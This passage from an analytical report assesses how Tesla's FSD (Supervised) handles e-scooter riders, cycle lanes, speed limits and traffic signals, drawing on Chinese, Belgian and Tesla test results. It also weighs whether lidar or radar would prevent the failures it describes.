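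In the simulation, a car travelling at 20 km/h approaches an e-scooter that crosses its lane at 14 to 17 km/h. The simulated rider moves according to a social force model, which treats intentions as if they were physical pushes:

**total force = pull towards the destination + push away from the car**

A "normal" rider responds to both forces, while an "aggressive" rider responds only to the first and does not try to avoid the car. The team ran the encounter with each type of rider and with a replay of the rider's recorded path. Without automatic braking, the car hit the scooter in all three runs. When the team added a rule to brake for a rider within a set distance ahead, the car stopped short of both the normal and the aggressive rider.

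The crash with the normal rider is weak evidence about real riders, because the chosen settings make the force pushing the rider away from the car very small. At one metre it is about 3 newtons, which changes the speed of a rider and scooter weighing 90 kilograms together by only 0.03 metres per second each second. Falling 1 metre per second below the desired speed produces a force of 100 newtons, so keeping up speed affects the simulated rider's motion far more than avoiding the car does. Many real riders would brake or swerve much earlier.

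The braking rule in the case study uses a margin of two seconds plus 3 metres, so a car travelling at 20 km/h brakes for any rider within about 14 metres ahead. On a street full of scooters, this caution could keep the car braking almost all the time. A usable system has to predict which riders will enter the car's path.

Combining learned prediction with explicit rules may help. *A Configurable Simulation Framework for Safety Assessment of Vulnerable Road Users* describes a method by Chen and colleagues that combines a neural network with a social force model. The method reduced the error in the predicted end point of a path by 11% compared with purely learned predictions. This is useful but modest compared with the 8-metre error that a wrong label can cause in two seconds.

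### Tesla's results at cycle lanes, pavements and tram tracks

Tesla reports that in its fixed-route test in six European cities, the car passed 7,098 of 7,108 interactions that required it to yield at a cycle lane (99.9%). It passed 4,197 of 4,202 at pavements and all 1,181 involving trams. The results have no row for e-scooters, mopeds or motorcycles. Tesla also lists "cyclist roads" as a test scenario, in which the car must predict the movements of large numbers of cyclists and overtake or yield safely, but gives no result for it.

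Tesla's count of cycle-lane interactions, which its summary calls "cyclist yields", probably includes every pass through a place that Tesla had marked in advance, whether or not anyone was riding there. In city A, the first in Tesla's tables, the car made 84 U-turns by day and 16 in rain, apparently one per run. It had 2,694 cycle-lane interactions by day and 512 in rain, or about 32 per run in both cases, and real cyclists would not turn up so regularly.

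The failure rate in encounters with riders could therefore be much higher than 0.1%. For example, if a rider was present at one place in 20 and all ten failures involved riders, the car failed in ten of about 355 encounters, or 2.8%. The one-in-20 figure is invented, and nobody can calculate the real rate until Tesla publishes the actual share.

The perfect tram result is also based on narrow evidence. Tesla's daytime and rain tables show tram interactions only in city A, with exactly seven per run. Passing the same seven places repeatedly is good evidence that the car can handle them, but they may not include a tram stop where passengers step into the road, or a street where cars and trams share a lane.

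Neither Tesla's European results nor Zheng's article and log give a scooter-specific failure rate for FSD (Supervised). The available evidence shows that the system sometimes mislabels e-scooter riders and often behaves well around cyclists, but not at what rate it does either.

### Driving in the cycle lane

A car can also endanger riders by entering their lane. In *First-hand Reports*, the Queensland owner says his Tesla "totally ignored the bicycle lane" while waiting at a traffic light in March 2026. *Politiken* found a Tesla on a cycle path in the company's own Copenhagen video, which suggests that the fault is not specific to Australia.

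Reports from China are similar. Carscoops mentions cars mistaking cycle lanes for turning lanes in early 2025, after Tesla first released its city functions there. A year later, the Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that owners had shared traffic tickets for several kinds of error, including entering cycle lanes. Owners with a ticket are more likely to post about their drive than owners without one, so these accounts are weak evidence of how often the fault occurs. But the same fault appears in reports from different countries over more than a year.

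Software that looks for drivable space can easily mistake a cycle lane for a car lane. The cycle lane is flat, often empty and runs beside the car's lane, and at a junction it may look like a short turning lane. Sometimes only a painted bicycle or a change in the road's colour distinguishes the two. Zheng suggests that road agencies repeat the bicycle symbol along the lane instead of painting it only at the start and end, so that a system that misses one symbol can still correct itself at a later one.

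Better cyclist detection would not fix this fault, because the lane can be empty when the car enters it and a rider may then arrive from behind. Similarly, a car that illegally overtakes a cyclist in a Belgian cycle street may have detected the cyclist but applied the wrong rule.

### City tests in China

The clearest independent results on scooters come from Dongchedi, a Chinese car-media company. Electrek's *Tesla tops 2nd Chinese self-driving test, with deadly results from some brands* describes how Dongchedi put 26 cars through nine city scenarios in 2025, on public roads closed for the test. The cars came from many manufacturers and had different sets of sensors, and their human drivers let the systems respond even when a collision followed.

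In one scenario, a scooter left a group of riders and moved into the lane in front of the car. About 16 of the 26 cars (62%) failed. The test took place by day, in good weather and at fairly low speed, so neither darkness nor lack of braking power explains the failures.

The earlier a car predicts that a scooter will change lanes, the less hard it has to brake. For example, a car is travelling at 40 km/h when a scooter moving at 20 km/h begins to enter its lane 12 metres ahead. They will collide in just over two seconds if neither changes speed. If the car starts braking after half a second, it can match the scooter's speed by braking gently, at 1.7 m/s². If it waits 1.5 seconds, until the scooter is fully in its lane, it has to brake at more than 4 m/s². After two seconds, no normal car can brake hard enough to avoid hitting the scooter.

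Another scenario tested whether the cars could anticipate a hazard from the riders' behavior. Two scooters stopped in their own lane to let four children cross, and the children then ran out in front of the car. A careful driver who saw the riders stop would suspect that someone was crossing. Some cars slowed early, but 11 hit the child dummies. iChongqing reports that 58% stopped safely for the child, which matches 15 of 26 cars.

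In the last scenario, a car turning sharply left had to avoid a scooter crossing the junction and then a pedestrian on the far side. Electrek reports that the Toyota bZ3X hit both. The Denza Z9 ran over the child dummy and kept driving.

The two Teslas did comparatively well. The Model X avoided a collision in eight of the nine scenarios, the Model 3 passed five, and both passed all three that involved scooters. In a roundabout scenario, however, the Model 3 avoided the other car by driving into the lane for bicycles and pedestrians. It took the correct route on a second attempt, so its result depended partly on which run was counted.

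The 62% figure is also imprecise, because with only 26 cars the same method could easily have produced a failure rate anywhere from about 40% to 80%. The cars were not independent samples, because some brands share a system, such as Huawei's, and behaved alike. Dongchedi designed the test to teach the public about the systems' limits, according to iChongqing, so it chose difficult situations. The result measures how often these cars failed one staged manoeuvre without human help. It does not measure how often riders make that manoeuvre, how often an attentive driver would prevent the crash, or how often the systems fail with stand-up e-scooters.

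Lu Guangquan of Beihang University in Beijing told Dongchedi that end-to-end systems depend heavily on their training examples. If drivers in the training data don't yield to cars already in a roundabout, the network learns to do the same. Similarly, a network trained on drivers who expect scooters to give way may learn to keep going when a rider moves across its path.

Tesla did much worse in a separate comparison on Chinese roads, which Carscoops attributes to a local car-review team. A Model Y needed 24 interventions and committed 34 traffic violations. The Li Auto L7 needed nine interventions and the Aito M9 needed 12, and each committed 14 violations. These totals are not rates per kilometre and do not separate errors involving riders, so they don't contradict the Teslas' good results in Dongchedi's scooter scenarios.

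### Streets full of two-wheelers

Keeping a safe following distance is much harder in rush hour in Hanoi or Taipei than when a single scooter cuts in, because scooters surround the cars and fill any space that opens. A car travelling at 20 km/h with a two-second gap has 11 metres in front of it. If a scooter moves into the middle of that space, the car has to drop back 5.5 metres to restore the gap, which takes more than five seconds if it drives 1 metre per second slower than the scooter. If another scooter moves in every five seconds, the car never restores the gap and keeps slowing down.

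The system could accept a shorter gap, as local drivers do, but would then have less time to respond if a rider ahead braked. Riders alongside leave even less time: a rider half a metre from the car who swerves towards it at 1 metre per second will touch it in half a second, before braking can slow the car much. In such traffic, safety depends on low speed and steady movement that riders can anticipate, and a sudden correction by the system or its driver can cause a collision.

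FSD (Supervised) has handled simpler versions of this problem. In March 2026, the Queensland owner was approaching a traffic light in heavy traffic when the car ahead moved off and his own stayed where it was. The delay surprised him until he noticed a motorcyclist filtering past. The system had responded to the rider before he did, and if he had pressed the accelerator to hurry the car, he could have caused a collision. Another entry from that month in *First-hand Reports* describes the system as cautious around a cyclist on a crowded road.

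Test programmes have only begun to cover city assistance in countries with many motorcycles. ASEAN NCAP's *IVASA Evaluation Protocol for Intelligent Driving Assistance* (2026) sets out a road test for Southeast Asia with 12 scored city conditions, half at roundabouts and half at junctions. Six of the 12 require another vehicle to interfere with the car, but none specifies a motorcycle or scooter. On a public road the interfering vehicle may well be a motorcycle, but those cases would not be scored separately.

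The scoring could also hide occasional failures with riders. If a car meets the same condition several times, ASEAN NCAP discards the lowest 10% of the results and averages the rest. A car that passed nine times but needed an emergency intervention the tenth time, because it had not detected a scooter, would still receive full marks for that condition.

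## Traffic signals, speed limits and local rules

A car can detect every road user and still break the law. Passing a cyclist slowly and with plenty of room is good driving on most roads but an offence on a Belgian cycle street. The rules on speed limits, stop signs and bus lanes also vary by country, street and sometimes time of day, so a supervising driver has to know the local rules as well as watch the traffic.

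### Missing a sign, misapplying it or exceeding a known limit

If a car passes a 30 km/h sign and then drives at 44 km/h, the camera may have missed the sign because a van was hiding it. The software may also have read the sign but applied the limit to the wrong stretch of road or the wrong hours. Or it may have the right limit, but the driver or manufacturer chose a setting that lets the car exceed it.

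Each error needs a different fix. Sharper cameras and repeated signs help with missed signs, but they do little for a car that reads a sign and then discards the limit at the next corner. That error requires better maps or better handling of the rules. If the car exceeds a limit it has identified correctly, engineers can change the setting, but whether they should is disputed.

After a car passes a 30 sign, the speed limit on its screen can help show which error occurred. If 30 never appears, the software probably missed the sign. If 30 appears but 50 soon replaces it, the software read the sign but misapplied it. If 30 stays on the screen while the car does 44, the software has identified the limit but the car is exceeding it.

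### The Belgian test of low-speed streets

The most detailed independent test of these errors comes from Johanna.be, a Belgian non-profit that campaigns for pedestrian and cyclist safety. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) presents the group's results from 30 km/h zones, residential zones and cycle streets. The group drove about 400 km between 17:00 on 20 July and 10:00 on 22 July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Tesla's self-driving mode showed many issue during tests in Brussels*.

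Auto.cz's *Letní test FSD v Belgii ukázal problémy s dodržováním rychlostního limitu* reports that the testers used one new Model 3 running FSD (Supervised) 14.2.2.6 in Standard mode, in dry weather. They switched off both functions that can raise the car's maximum speed above the limit it has identified, so these functions cannot explain the speeding.

| Type of street | Limit | Places tested | Places where the car exceeded the limit | Mean top speed in those places | Places with a wrong limit on the screen |
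|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h streets, Brussels region | 30 km/h | 29 | 16 (55%) | 44 km/h | about 90% |
| Residential zones | 20 km/h | 12 | 5 (42%) | about 26 km/h | about two-thirds |
| Cycle streets | 30 km/h | 6 | no count published | no figure published | all 6 |

The group recorded the car's highest speed on each stretch. On the 16 stretches where the car broke the limit, these peaks averaged 44 km/h, which several news reports misleadingly give as the car's average speed. On clearly signed stretches with free-flowing traffic, the car exceeded the limit in 59% of cases, and the average peak was nearly 46 km/h.

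A peak of 44 km/h is still dangerous on a street where pedestrians cross. A car that can stop in about 9 metres from 30 km/h needs about 17 metres from 44 km/h. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, the car stops in time from 30 km/h, but from 44 km/h it hits the child at about 35 km/h. Johanna.be cites a World Health Organization estimate that a pedestrian is nearly six times as likely to die when struck at 44 km/h as at 30 km/h.

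### How 30 became 50 on the screen

Autoblog.nl's *Tesla FSD rijdt continu te hard in België* reports that in many zones the screen showed the 30 km/h sign, then changed the limit to 50 km/h a few seconds later without a new sign. In those zones, the error occurred after the camera had read the sign correctly.

The testers also drove the same routes in a Citroën C3 with a conventional sign reader, which recognised every sign and always displayed 30 as the limit. This makes unclear signs an unlikely explanation. The result is weaker evidence that the Citroën handles speed limits better in general, because a reader that kept displaying the last sign would also get a perfect score inside a 30 km/h zone. A fuller test would check that the reader stops displaying 30 when the zone ends.

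An outdated map could have caused the Tesla's error, if the software gave the map priority over the sign. The software could also have treated a zone sign as an ordinary speed sign. An ordinary Belgian speed sign applies only up to the next junction, while a zone sign covers every street until a sign ends the zone, so the software would have stopped applying the zone's limit at the first junction. The published results do not distinguish between these possible causes.

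A default of 50 km/h is particularly unsuitable in Brussels. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* states that 30 km/h is the general rule, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20 in residential zones. When the software cannot determine the limit there reliably, it should assume 30. Driving a kilometre at 30 instead of 50 adds 48 seconds, a small delay compared with the risk of speeding past a school.

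The screen showed the wrong speed limit on about 26 of the 29 stretches, but the car exceeded the actual limit on only 16. On the others, something else kept its speed down, such as traffic, a narrow street or the network's cautious driving. So the displayed limit seems to act as a maximum that the car does not always reach.

Displaying the wrong speed limit also makes supervision harder, because the driver has to remember a sign that the car's screen contradicts. In an article in The Straits Times, the group compares the display to a passenger who keeps assuring the driver that the limit is 50. The driver is still clearly responsible in law. According to the same article, the Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in Belgium, told Reuters that the driver "remains 100 per cent responsible".

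### Cycle streets and courteous driving

The six cycle streets caused a different kind of rule error. Politie's *De regels van een fietszone* (2025) quotes the Belgian highway code for cycle zones, which also have a 30 km/h limit. Cyclists may use the full width of the carriageway if it is open only in their direction, and the right-hand half if traffic runs both ways. Cars may enter but may not overtake cyclists or riders of fast electric bicycles.

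The shape of the road does not indicate the ban on overtaking cyclists. A network that has learned to pass slow cyclists whenever there is room will try to do so here unless it recognises the sign and interprets it correctly. On the test drives, the car repeatedly tried to overtake, and the supervising driver had to stop several attempts. A driver who did not know the rule might have let the car continue and logged no intervention.

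The group also found that the car was generally cautious around pedestrians and cyclists, and often gave way to them without being forced to. The group concludes that this does not make up for the car's speeding and its violations of cycle-street rules.

Carscoops' *Belgian Test Finds Tesla FSD Speeding And Trying To Pass Cyclists Illegally* points out that a test of one car, one software version and selected roads cannot establish how often other Teslas behave this way. Even if the 29 stretches were a random sample, the true share of stretches with speeding could be anywhere from about 36% to 74%. For the 12 residential zones, the range is 15% to 72%.

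The 55% may also depend on how the group counted. It made 59 passes over the 29 stretches but reported results by stretch. If one fast pass was enough to count a stretch as a violation, the share of passes with speeding was lower. The test also did not compare the software with human drivers, many of whom exceed 30 km/h in Brussels. The wrong display is the firmest finding, because it occurred on nearly every stretch and does not depend on how other people drive.

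### Tesla's case for exceeding a detected limit

Tesla asked European regulators to let its cars exceed a detected speed limit in certain cases, so that they can keep to an appropriate speed for the surrounding traffic. It argues that the detected limit is sometimes wrong. If the software detects a limit of 80 km/h on a 120 km/h motorway, obeying it would leave the car 40 km/h slower than the vehicles coming up behind. In such cases, a function that Tesla calls "vision max speed" can raise the car's maximum speed. Owners appear to know it as Contextual Max Speed.

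Study 8 on Tesla's evidence dashboard tests whether the function makes the car drive too fast. Tesla randomly selected 708 moments from its European engineering fleet. In each, the function had raised the maximum speed, the car was exceeding the limit the system had determined, and at least one other vehicle was ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. Tesla compared the car's speed with the median and highest speeds of the surrounding vehicles.

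Tesla excluded cases in which the car's speed or the median traffic speed was below 25 km/h, which left 680. The car drove at or below the median speed in 668 of them (98%). In the other 12, it drove slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle.

These results support only the claim that the car rarely outpaces traffic when the function is active. But on a street with one lane in each direction, a car cannot go faster than the one ahead for long. If the Tesla is in front, the driver behind may be matching its speed. Two cars doing 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone would therefore count as a success, whichever set the pace.

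The study's selection criteria also exclude the Belgian failures. The Tesla in Brussels drove at 44 km/h while its screen showed a limit of 50 km/h. Because it was below the limit the system had determined, the case would not qualify for the study. Driving on an empty street would not qualify either, because the study requires another vehicle nearby. Tesla also does not say how many of the 680 cases came from 30 km/h zones, or how often the car exceeds the legal limit.

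### Whether matching traffic is safe at 30 km/h

On a motorway, a slow car is dangerous mainly because of the faster vehicles behind it. Matching their speed reduces this danger, and nobody should be crossing on foot. On a 30 km/h street, pedestrians and cyclists are most at risk, and matching the speed of other cars does not make it safer for a pedestrian to cross.

Suppose the traffic in such a street is moving at 44 km/h. If the Tesla keeps to 30, the car behind has to slow by 14 km/h, and its driver may become impatient or try to overtake. If the Tesla matches the traffic, it needs nearly twice the distance to stop for someone stepping out. The risk from the driver behind is real, but city drivers slow down for turning cars, buses and cyclists all the time, so matching traffic is a poor reason to exceed a correctly identified limit of 30.

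The argument is stronger when the limit is in doubt. If the software displays 30 km/h on a road where the limit is 50, steady traffic at 50 is some evidence that it has made a mistake. But steady traffic at 44 could mean either that the limit is 50 or that it is 30 and people are speeding, so in that case the speed of other cars doesn't show which limit applies.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) makes a similar objection. Its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) calls on the European Commission and member states to reject two functions, though it does not ask them to ban the whole system. According to Auto.cz's *Tesla FSD znovu naráží na rychlostní limity*, the group accepts that road layout, markings and infrastructure can help the software work out the limit, but objects to using the speed of other cars because their drivers may be speeding.

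The other function, Speed Offset, lets the driver set a maximum speed a fixed percentage above the detected limit. ETSC says the offset can be as high as 50%, which would allow 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone. It argues that this breaches UN Regulation 171, the international rule for this kind of driver assistance, which forbids a default maximum speed above the determined limit. ETSC also says Tesla's European exemption did not cover the function.

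ETSC does not claim as clear a legal breach for matching traffic as it does for Speed Offset. Tesla's manual says the driver is responsible for the car's speed whether or not the system is on, but that does not settle what the system may legally offer the driver.

Rejecting both functions would not have prevented the speeding in Brussels, because both were off. A misread speed limit could also combine with the driver's chosen offset. If the software mistook a 30 km/h street for a 50 km/h one and the driver had chosen a 50% offset, the car could drive at up to 75 km/h.

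### Traffic lights, stop signs and bus lanes

In Tesla's fixed-route test in six European cities, the car passed 97.5% of 34,024 interactions with traffic lights. It did worse at stop signs (92.9% of 2,707) and where it had to keep out of a bus lane (92.9% of 1,329).

The table gives the daytime failures, with the cities in the same order as before. Electronic speed signs are signs whose displayed limit can change.

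| City | Traffic lights | Stop signs | Keeping out of bus lanes | Electronic speed signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 228 of 5,497 (4.1%) | none on route | 0 of 252 | 0 of 1,344 |
| B | 209 of 6,920 (3.0%) | 37 of 452 (8.2%) | 0 of 114 | 17 of 339 (5.0%) |
| C | 30 of 1,116 (2.7%) | none on route | none on route | 33 of 248 (13.3%) |
| D | 40 of 2,880 (1.4%) | 3 of 128 (2.3%) | none on route | none on route |
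| E | 58 of 3,705 (1.6%) | 12 of 855 (1.4%) | 3 of 190 (1.6%) | none on route |
| F | 26 of 4,656 (0.6%) | 69 of 582 (11.9%) | 58 of 291 (19.9%) | none on route |

City F had the best results at traffic lights but the worst at stop signs and bus lanes, so a general lack of driving skill is a poor explanation for its failures. Judging by the counts, each run in city F probably passed the same six stop signs and three bus lanes. If all 58 bus-lane failures happened in one lane, the car failed there about 60% of the time. A faded marking, an unusual layout or a lane reserved for buses only at certain hours could produce this pattern, but Tesla does not publish the cause.

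In city A, the car passed about 65 traffic lights per run and failed at two or three of them. In city F, it failed at about one light every four runs. Tesla does not separate nearly running a red light from stopping at the wrong line or obeying another lane's signal, though these errors differ greatly in danger. Darkness made little difference at traffic lights, where the failure rate was 2.4% by day and 2.8% at other times. Stop signs, which don't emit light, had failure rates of 6% by day and 10% at other times, although a different mix of cities may explain some of the gap.

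Many electronic signs flicker faster than the eye can follow, so a camera with a short exposure can capture a sign partly or completely dark. This may have contributed to the result in city C, but the perfect result in city A shows that the car can read at least some of these signs reliably.

In city F, the car failed at 69 stop signs but only 17 junctions by day, even though stop signs normally stand at junctions. Tesla must therefore have attributed most of these takeovers to the sign alone, so the city's 99.9% pass rate for junctions leaves out most of the times the driver had to step in at a stop sign.

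Tesla's test can miss speeding because it counts a failure only if the system is disengaged, and a driver is unlikely to switch the system off for doing 26 km/h in a 20 km/h zone. This may be why the car passed 196 of 199 "living streets", Tesla's term for low-speed zones where pedestrians have priority, but exceeded the limit in five of the 12 Belgian residential zones.

### NHTSA's investigation of traffic violations

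The US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into traffic-law violations by Teslas with the system on, including driving through red lights and into oncoming lanes. The investigation covered about 2.88 million cars and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. It is separate from the investigation of crashes in poor visibility.

These numbers are from when the case was opened and don't include anything that happened later. They amount to one report for every 50,000 cars, but this is not a violation rate, because violations that caused no harm or that drivers prevented often go unreported.

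### School zones and level crossings

A school-zone sign may set a limit of 40 km/h for two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon, on school days only. Reading the number is easier for the software than determining whether the limit applies. For that, it also has to read the hours, check the time and work out whether the school is open, which depends on weekends, public holidays and term dates.

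Zheng reports that his team in Queensland had to intervene more than 90% of the time at time-restricted limits such as school zones. In one case the car slowed to the school limit in the evening, when it did not apply. Needless slowing can annoy the drivers behind, but a car that misses an active limit passes the school at full speed. Zheng does not give the number of zones or the share of each mistake.

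Tesla's European test had nearly the opposite result, with 649 passes in 652 school-zone interactions. The difference probably reflects the tests more than the roads. Only two of the six cities had school zones on their daytime routes, and judging by the counts, there were about five zones in all. The limits there may have applied at all hours, which would remove the hardest part of the task, working out when they apply. The test also ran from June to November, so some drives took place during the summer holidays.

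NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed posted limits in active school zones. NHTSA opened a review on 9 October to decide whether to investigate an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The document lists one complaint, three social media reports and no crashes. The petition is weak evidence about Level 2 cars because it concerns driverless taxis and NHTSA has not yet ruled on it.

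At a level crossing, the car must stay off the tracks unless there is room for it on the other side. This conflicts with the habit of pulling up behind the car in front. If the car ahead stops with its rear bumper 5 metres past the rails, a 4.8-metre car that stops 2 metres behind it would have its last 1.8 metres over the track.

Zheng describes one such incident, in which the car ahead stopped near a crossing and he braked hard because his own car could have ended up on the rails. He could not safely have waited to see whether the system would stop in time. Tesla's European results have no separate category for level crossings. The closest may be "dynamic barrier", with 336 passes in 339 interactions, but Tesla does not define the term, and an open barrier does not show that the queue beyond it has stopped.

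## Which failures radar or lidar would prevent

Lidar and radar would give a car's software better measurements of distance and speed, but they would not help it determine that a 30 km/h limit continues past the next junction. Their benefit in city driving therefore depends on the kind of error, and many of the errors that drivers and testers report have little to do with distance.

### What each sensor measures

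A lidar sends out short laser pulses and times their echoes. The light has to travel to the object and back, so:

**distance = speed of light × echo time ÷ 2**

A lidar pulse reflected by a cyclist 60 metres away returns after 400 nanoseconds, and a timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by only 15 centimetres. The measurement does not depend on the cyclist's size or the slope of the road, either of which can put a camera's estimate off by 10 metres or more. The lidar sweeps its pulses across the street, so the reflections also trace the shapes of objects. It works in the dark because it supplies its own light.

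Lidar points spread out with distance. A lidar that takes a reading every 0.2 degrees horizontally and every degree vertically records between two and six points on an adult rider 60 metres away, too few to show much of a shape. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists poor recognition of pedestrians and cyclists among lidar's main limitations. Lidar also cannot measure the colour of a traffic light.

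Radar uses radio waves. The frequency of the echo shifts when the object and the car are getting closer or further apart:

**frequency shift = 2 × closing speed × radar frequency ÷ speed of light**

Radar measures speed directly from the frequency shift of its reflected signal, while a camera system has to compare several pictures. At 77 gigahertz, a closing speed of 50 km/h shifts the frequency by about 7,100 hertz. But the radar measures only movement towards or away from the car, so a scooter crossing directly in front produces almost no shift of its own.

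According to *Collaborative Perception Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2025), radar works at night and through fog, rain and dust, but has low resolution, gets weak echoes from pedestrians and can report false objects where there is metal. A radar that cannot separate directions less than 4 degrees apart blurs an object 40 metres away across nearly 3 metres, so it may not distinguish a stationary van in the car's lane from one parked beside that lane.

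Cameras capture finer detail than radar or lidar, and only cameras can read colours, printed signs and signals, so a car with radar and lidar still needs them.

### Combining readings that disagree

Sensor fusion means combining the readings from different sensors. The software first has to match the readings in time and position, because a car at 50 km/h moves 0.7 metres in a twentieth of a second. Many systems then place all the readings on one top-down grid of the street, and a neural network learns how much weight to give each sensor.

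Radar may report a stationary object 40 metres ahead when the cameras detect nothing. The echo could come from a metal drain cover or from a grey trailer that blends into the road surface. If each sensor independently misses 5% of objects, a car that brakes when either one reports an object misses only 0.25%, but it also brakes for both sensors' false alarms. A car that brakes only when both report an object has fewer false alarms but misses almost 10% of objects, more than either sensor would miss alone.

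A better system adjusts the weight it gives each sensor as conditions change. *SARFusion* (2026) keeps separate predictions from the camera, the lidar and the two combined, and chooses between them according to the scene. *RAF* (2026) weights camera, lidar and radar by their reliability. In nine of the 58 recordings used to test RAF, weather hid every object from the camera. In another 28, it hid only part of the view, so ignoring the camera altogether would discard useful information.

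Engineers cannot easily inspect a network's learned weights. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) made an explicit map of each sensor's reliability and added it to four existing fusion systems. Detection scores rose by 0.1 to 1.3 points, and rose least in the system whose weighting was already the most adaptive.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

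When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, Elon Musk wrote that its cameras had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the ratio of useful signal to noise. In the same post, quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, he argued that because "humans drive with eyes & biological neural nets", cameras and artificial neural networks were the only general solution to self-driving.

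Roads are built for sight, with painted lanes, printed signs and coloured lights. This is a good reason to think a car needs cameras, and some evidence that cameras could be enough where people drive well. But human drivers also crash in fog and glare, so the design of roads gives little reason to rule out a second sensor.

A low-resolution radar that often registers drain covers as obstacles can make a good camera system worse, while a higher-resolution one may improve it. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), relaying an Electrek report, says Musk conceded in private messages that high-resolution radar with cameras would beat cameras alone, but held that no satisfactory radar was available. It also says NHTSA has asked Tesla for an internal document about radar, along with the related tests and messages.

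Cost is the strongest part of Tesla's case. Nebot and Berrio Perez estimate that the hardware on a Waymo car costs about ten times as much as that on a comparable Tesla. Cheaper hardware lets a company put more cars on the road and record more rare situations for training, including moments when a driver corrected the software. This could reduce errors that no distance sensor would fix. But that estimate compares a Tesla with a robotaxi, and Mercedes-Benz already fits five radars to a car it sells to private buyers.

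Some independent researchers also think cameras can perform well without other sensors. *PRIX* (2025) presents a camera-only driving model that rivals systems with several kinds of sensor, but says lidar "remains important for robustness". *Camera-Only Bird's Eye View Perception* (2025) reports that its system reaches 92.1% of the detection performance of lidar-based systems, and that the remaining gap is mainly in distance accuracy, especially for far-off objects and in poor conditions.

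### The case for adding lidar and radar

Supporters of extra sensors want direct distance measurements and a backup for when the cameras fail. Waymo uses cameras, lidar and radar in its driverless taxis for these reasons. Jalopnik asks why a carmaker would not use technology that perceives more than a person can. It argues that the conditions behind the Tesla crashes NHTSA is investigating have little effect on radar or lidar.

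Radar can generally back up cameras in bad weather and glare, but lidar is more limited. According to *SARFusion*, snow, rain and fog can disturb lidar readings as well as camera images, while strong sunlight mainly affects the images. Lidar would therefore be a better backup against glare than against fog.

Radar or lidar is most valuable as a backup when it fails independently of the camera. Darkness affects a camera but not a lidar, so their errors should overlap less at night. A parked van blocks the view of both, so adding lidar would not help detect what is behind it.

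### Sorting the errors

The table applies this to errors from city driving. The answers follow from what the sensors measure and are not test results.

| Error | Would lidar help? | Would radar help? |
|---|---|---|
| Losing the vehicle ahead in sun glare | Probably | Probably |
| Losing the vehicle ahead in fog or dust | Partly | Probably |
| Misjudging the distance of an oncoming car | Yes | Yes, and it measures closing speed |
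| Missing a child behind a parked van | No | Rarely |
| Labelling an e-scooter rider as a pedestrian | Sometimes, from shape | Sometimes, from speed |
| Mispredicting whether a car will leave a roundabout | Little | A little, if the car slows |
| Choosing a lane too late | No | No |
| Dropping a 30 km/h limit after a junction | No | No |
| Overtaking a cyclist in a cycle street | No | No |

Radar and lidar would help most with errors caused by misjudged distance or poor visibility, but people hidden from view remain a problem. A Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) reports that the child had come out from behind a parked car and that the Waymo slowed considerably before impact.

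Radar could help correct some wrong labels and predictions, but not all. In the earlier example, an e-scooter rider travelling at 20 km/h was 12 metres from a crossing and the car was 18 metres from it. After correcting for the car's own movement, a radar would measure the rider approaching at 3.1 metres per second, compared with 0.8 for someone walking. That difference could expose a wrong label. Once the rider was only 2 metres from the car's path, the readings for a rider and a walker would differ by less than half a metre per second.

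Systems that add radar or lidar still rely mostly on the camera to classify objects. *CLIFE* (2026), a roadside system tested at junctions in Chattanooga, Tennessee, uses camera images for detailed categories such as scooter riders and lidar mainly for geometry. *DinoRADE* (2026) combines radar with cameras for bad weather and still sometimes misclassifies a person standing on a scooter as a pedestrian. Motorcycles made up only 1% of its normal-weather training data, so more examples might help as much as another sensor.

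Choosing a lane and following traffic rules depend on signs, maps and knowledge of the law. Lidar can show a kerb between two lanes, but not which lane leads to the destination.

### The same scenes with different sensors

Cao and colleagues ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same street scenes and recorded which objects each found. The table combines their published shares for 187,544 objects in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings.

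| Objects | Camera found | Lidar found | At least one found | Share of the camera's misses that lidar found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 57% | 72% | 77% | 46% |
| Pedestrians | 42% | 49% | 63% | 36% |
| Bicycles | 36% | 40% | 54% | 29% |
| All objects within 10 m | 81% | 84% | 95% | 72% |
| All objects at 10–30 m | 58% | 69% | 80% | 54% |

Lidar found many objects that the camera missed, though it helped less with bicycles than with cars. The camera also found 27% of the pedestrians that lidar missed. If the two sensors' errors had been independent, both would have missed 13% of objects at 10–30 metres, but both missed 20%. A second sensor is still a useful backup, but multiplying the two miss rates overstates its benefit.

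Many of the camera's misses may be pedestrians it detected but placed slightly wrongly, because a detection counted only if its position overlapped enough with the true one when viewed from above. For a pedestrian whose box is 0.7 metres wide, a position error of about 40 centimetres would count as a miss. These miss rates therefore don't mean that a car would fail to detect half the pedestrians around it. The results are not separated by weather or lighting, so they can't show how much lidar helps at night.

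Better detection does not always improve driving. *LEAD* (2025) tested how sensors affect driving by training the same network with different sensors and running each version in a simulator. Each version received a score out of 100, which combined the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. On long routes, the network scored 43 with cameras alone, 52 with either lidar or radar added, and 54 with both. On short routes, the share of drives without a violation rose from 79.5% with cameras alone to about 85% with lidar, radar or both added.

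One range sensor thus provided most of the benefit. The radar result is the more reliable of the two, because its long-route scores varied much less between training runs. A larger network also raised the score of a similar car with all three sensors from 57 to 62, so better software can produce similar gains. The networks learned from 73 hours of simulated driving, so the experiment does not test Tesla's central claim that a huge amount of real driving data can make up for missing sensors.

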